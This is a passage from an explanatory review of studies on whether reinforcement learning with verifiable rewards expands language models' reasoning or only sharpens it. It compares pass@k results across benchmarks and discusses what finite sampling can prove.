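RL nearly quadruples accuracy on single attempts, but the model can no longer solve a problem it once could. Yue and colleagues saw something similar over one of their training runs, as accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to training on a limited number of samples, which can commit the model to a wrong approach on problems where the right one is rare.

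Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its correct responses to the hardest problems it solved. Of the 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one response with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 problems did, after they set aside one unclear case. For code, guessing a program that passes every test is practically impossible.

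They also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already typical of the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexity as low as the base model's own more likely responses. This is weaker evidence than the sampling results because it covers only two AIME problems, and an average over a long response can hide an unlikely step. A single "wait" with a probability of 0.1% in an otherwise predictable response of 1,000 tokens raises perplexity by less than 1%, yet the whole solution may depend on it.

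Unlike the RL-trained models, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses stayed well ahead of the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns that RL does not. Some of the difference may come from the base model's short context.

### Evidence that RL adds solutions

The ProRL project (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model developed solution strategies beyond its base capabilities after about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours of RL on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL kept training stable with a KL penalty, occasional resets and controls on the variety of the model's output. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about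 six times ProRL's compute, but their curves track average pass rates rather than pass@k.

Mistral-Small-24B's results are harder to reconcile with the sharpening account. Zeng and colleagues found that RL raised its pass@k by 13 to 30 points on two student competitions, for k up to 128. Late in training, the model succeeded more often in one attempt than the base model did in eight. Yue and colleagues tested Zeng's Qwen and Llama models but not this one. Its checking and backtracking also increased the most, so it may have gained new solutions because it had more habits left to learn. However, the base model could still catch up at 1,024 attempts.

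Tang and colleagues suggest that both sides are right at different times. Early in Ring's training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening.

This observation is useful because a study that compares only the start and end of training would miss it. But some of the early rise could come from the base model learning to finish its answers in the required format. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" in the base model, and say elsewhere that RL cannot exceed an upper bound set by pretraining. So their idea of discovery is closer to making very rare solutions usable than to inventing new ones.

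Prompting can also make RL seem to expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studied a model that can answer with or without a separate thinking section. With thinking off, RL raised pass@k even at large k, but most of this gain matched what the original model could already do with thinking on. When thinking was enabled both before and after RL, single-attempt accuracy rose by 7.2 points and responses became 25% shorter, but the range of solvable problems did not grow overall.

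*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* proposes that the effect of RL is determined by the starting point. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and the paper argues that RL mostly sharpens when the model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions during SFT. This cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results unless pretraining included similar solutions, because their mathematics models were trained with RL directly from base models, without SFT.

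Another positive result comes from a search agent, though it was tested with few attempts. In *KARL* (2026), the agent trained with RL did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new capabilities. But a model that solves a problem 4% of the time has about a 52% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, so many of the problems the base model failed to solve may have been difficult rather than impossible for it.

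### Results that differ by task

The most detailed data so far come from Cheng and colleagues, who sampled 1,024 responses to every problem in six benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's results before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model moves boxes to their targets, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 4 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | After RL, 1,024 attempts |
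|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 73.0% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 69.1% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The RL run sampled about 1.6 million responses. On four of the six benchmarks, the model then solved almost exactly as many problems in one attempt as it had in four attempts before RL. This comparison understates what RL adds in practice, because four attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one.

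At 1,024 attempts, the base model was ahead on AIME 2024 and behind on AIME 2025, but each difference was only two problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one of those two problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse such a result.

The BoxNet results are more convincing. Coverage rose from 34 to 51 problems out of 100, and to 67 when the training problems also included code. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems, and its coverage rose from 16 to 30 even though its accuracy on single attempts fell. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before RL and succeeded 749 times afterwards. In the pair of responses that Cheng and colleagues examined, both were in the correct format, but the plan from before RL delivered only one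 of three boxes.

RL can remove solutions just as completely. On one CodeContests problem, the Qwen base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and code, every program it wrote was too slow. Across the whole benchmark, the trained model stopped solving 22 problems and started solving 12 others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result in a separate experiment, in which GRPO lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. A small net change in pass@k can therefore hide substantial gains and losses.

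### What a finite number of attempts can prove

A correct response proves that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it can reason its way to it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that when there are few possible answers, enough attempts will produce one that is right by accident. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so the GPQA-Diamond scores at 1,024 attempts mean very little. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess evenly, but the chance of lucky guesses is a good reason to trust the BoxNet and code results more, or to read the models' reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did.

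Failure proves less. If a model fails k times in a row, its true success rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. With 95% confidence, the rate is below:

- 17% after 16 failures;
- 2.3% after 128 failures;
- 0.29% after 1,024 failures.

For the BoxNet problem that Gemma learned, this means that RL raised the success rate at least 250-fold, but not that the model had no chance of solving it before RL. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, and Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Saying that a base model cannot solve a problem is therefore useful only if the number of attempts is given.

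For the same reason, an increase in pass@k does not prove that RL taught a new strategy. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, pass@k can rise or fall even though RL changes only how often a model uses the strategies it already has. Pass@k is most sensitive to problems whose success rate is near 1/k. If RL increases the use of a strategy from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 100, the chance of solving a problem that needs it within 1,024 attempts rises from 1% to almost 100%.

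The sampling settings matter too. Yue and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both discarded the least likely tokens at each step, keeping those that made up 95% of the probability. They also lowered the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. A base model that would otherwise write "wait" 1% of the time at some point in a solution may never write it there under these settings. RL training usually samples without such cuts, so it can reinforce a step that the base model could not produce in the test. Yue and colleagues also tried other temperatures, and the base model still did better when they raised the trained model's temperature to make its responses as varied as the base model's.

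Similar limits apply to claims that long reasoning emerged from nothing. The correct base-model responses that Yue and colleagues found among 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME 2024 problems tended to be long and reflective, so those models did not need RL to produce long CoT. Mistral-Small-24B is a better candidate for true emergence because it almost never checked its work before RL. But even if 1,024 of its base responses contained no checks, the true rate could be as high as 0.29%. At that rate, one of Zeng and colleagues' batches of 8,192 responses would include about 24 with a check, which may be enough for RL to begin reinforcing checking.
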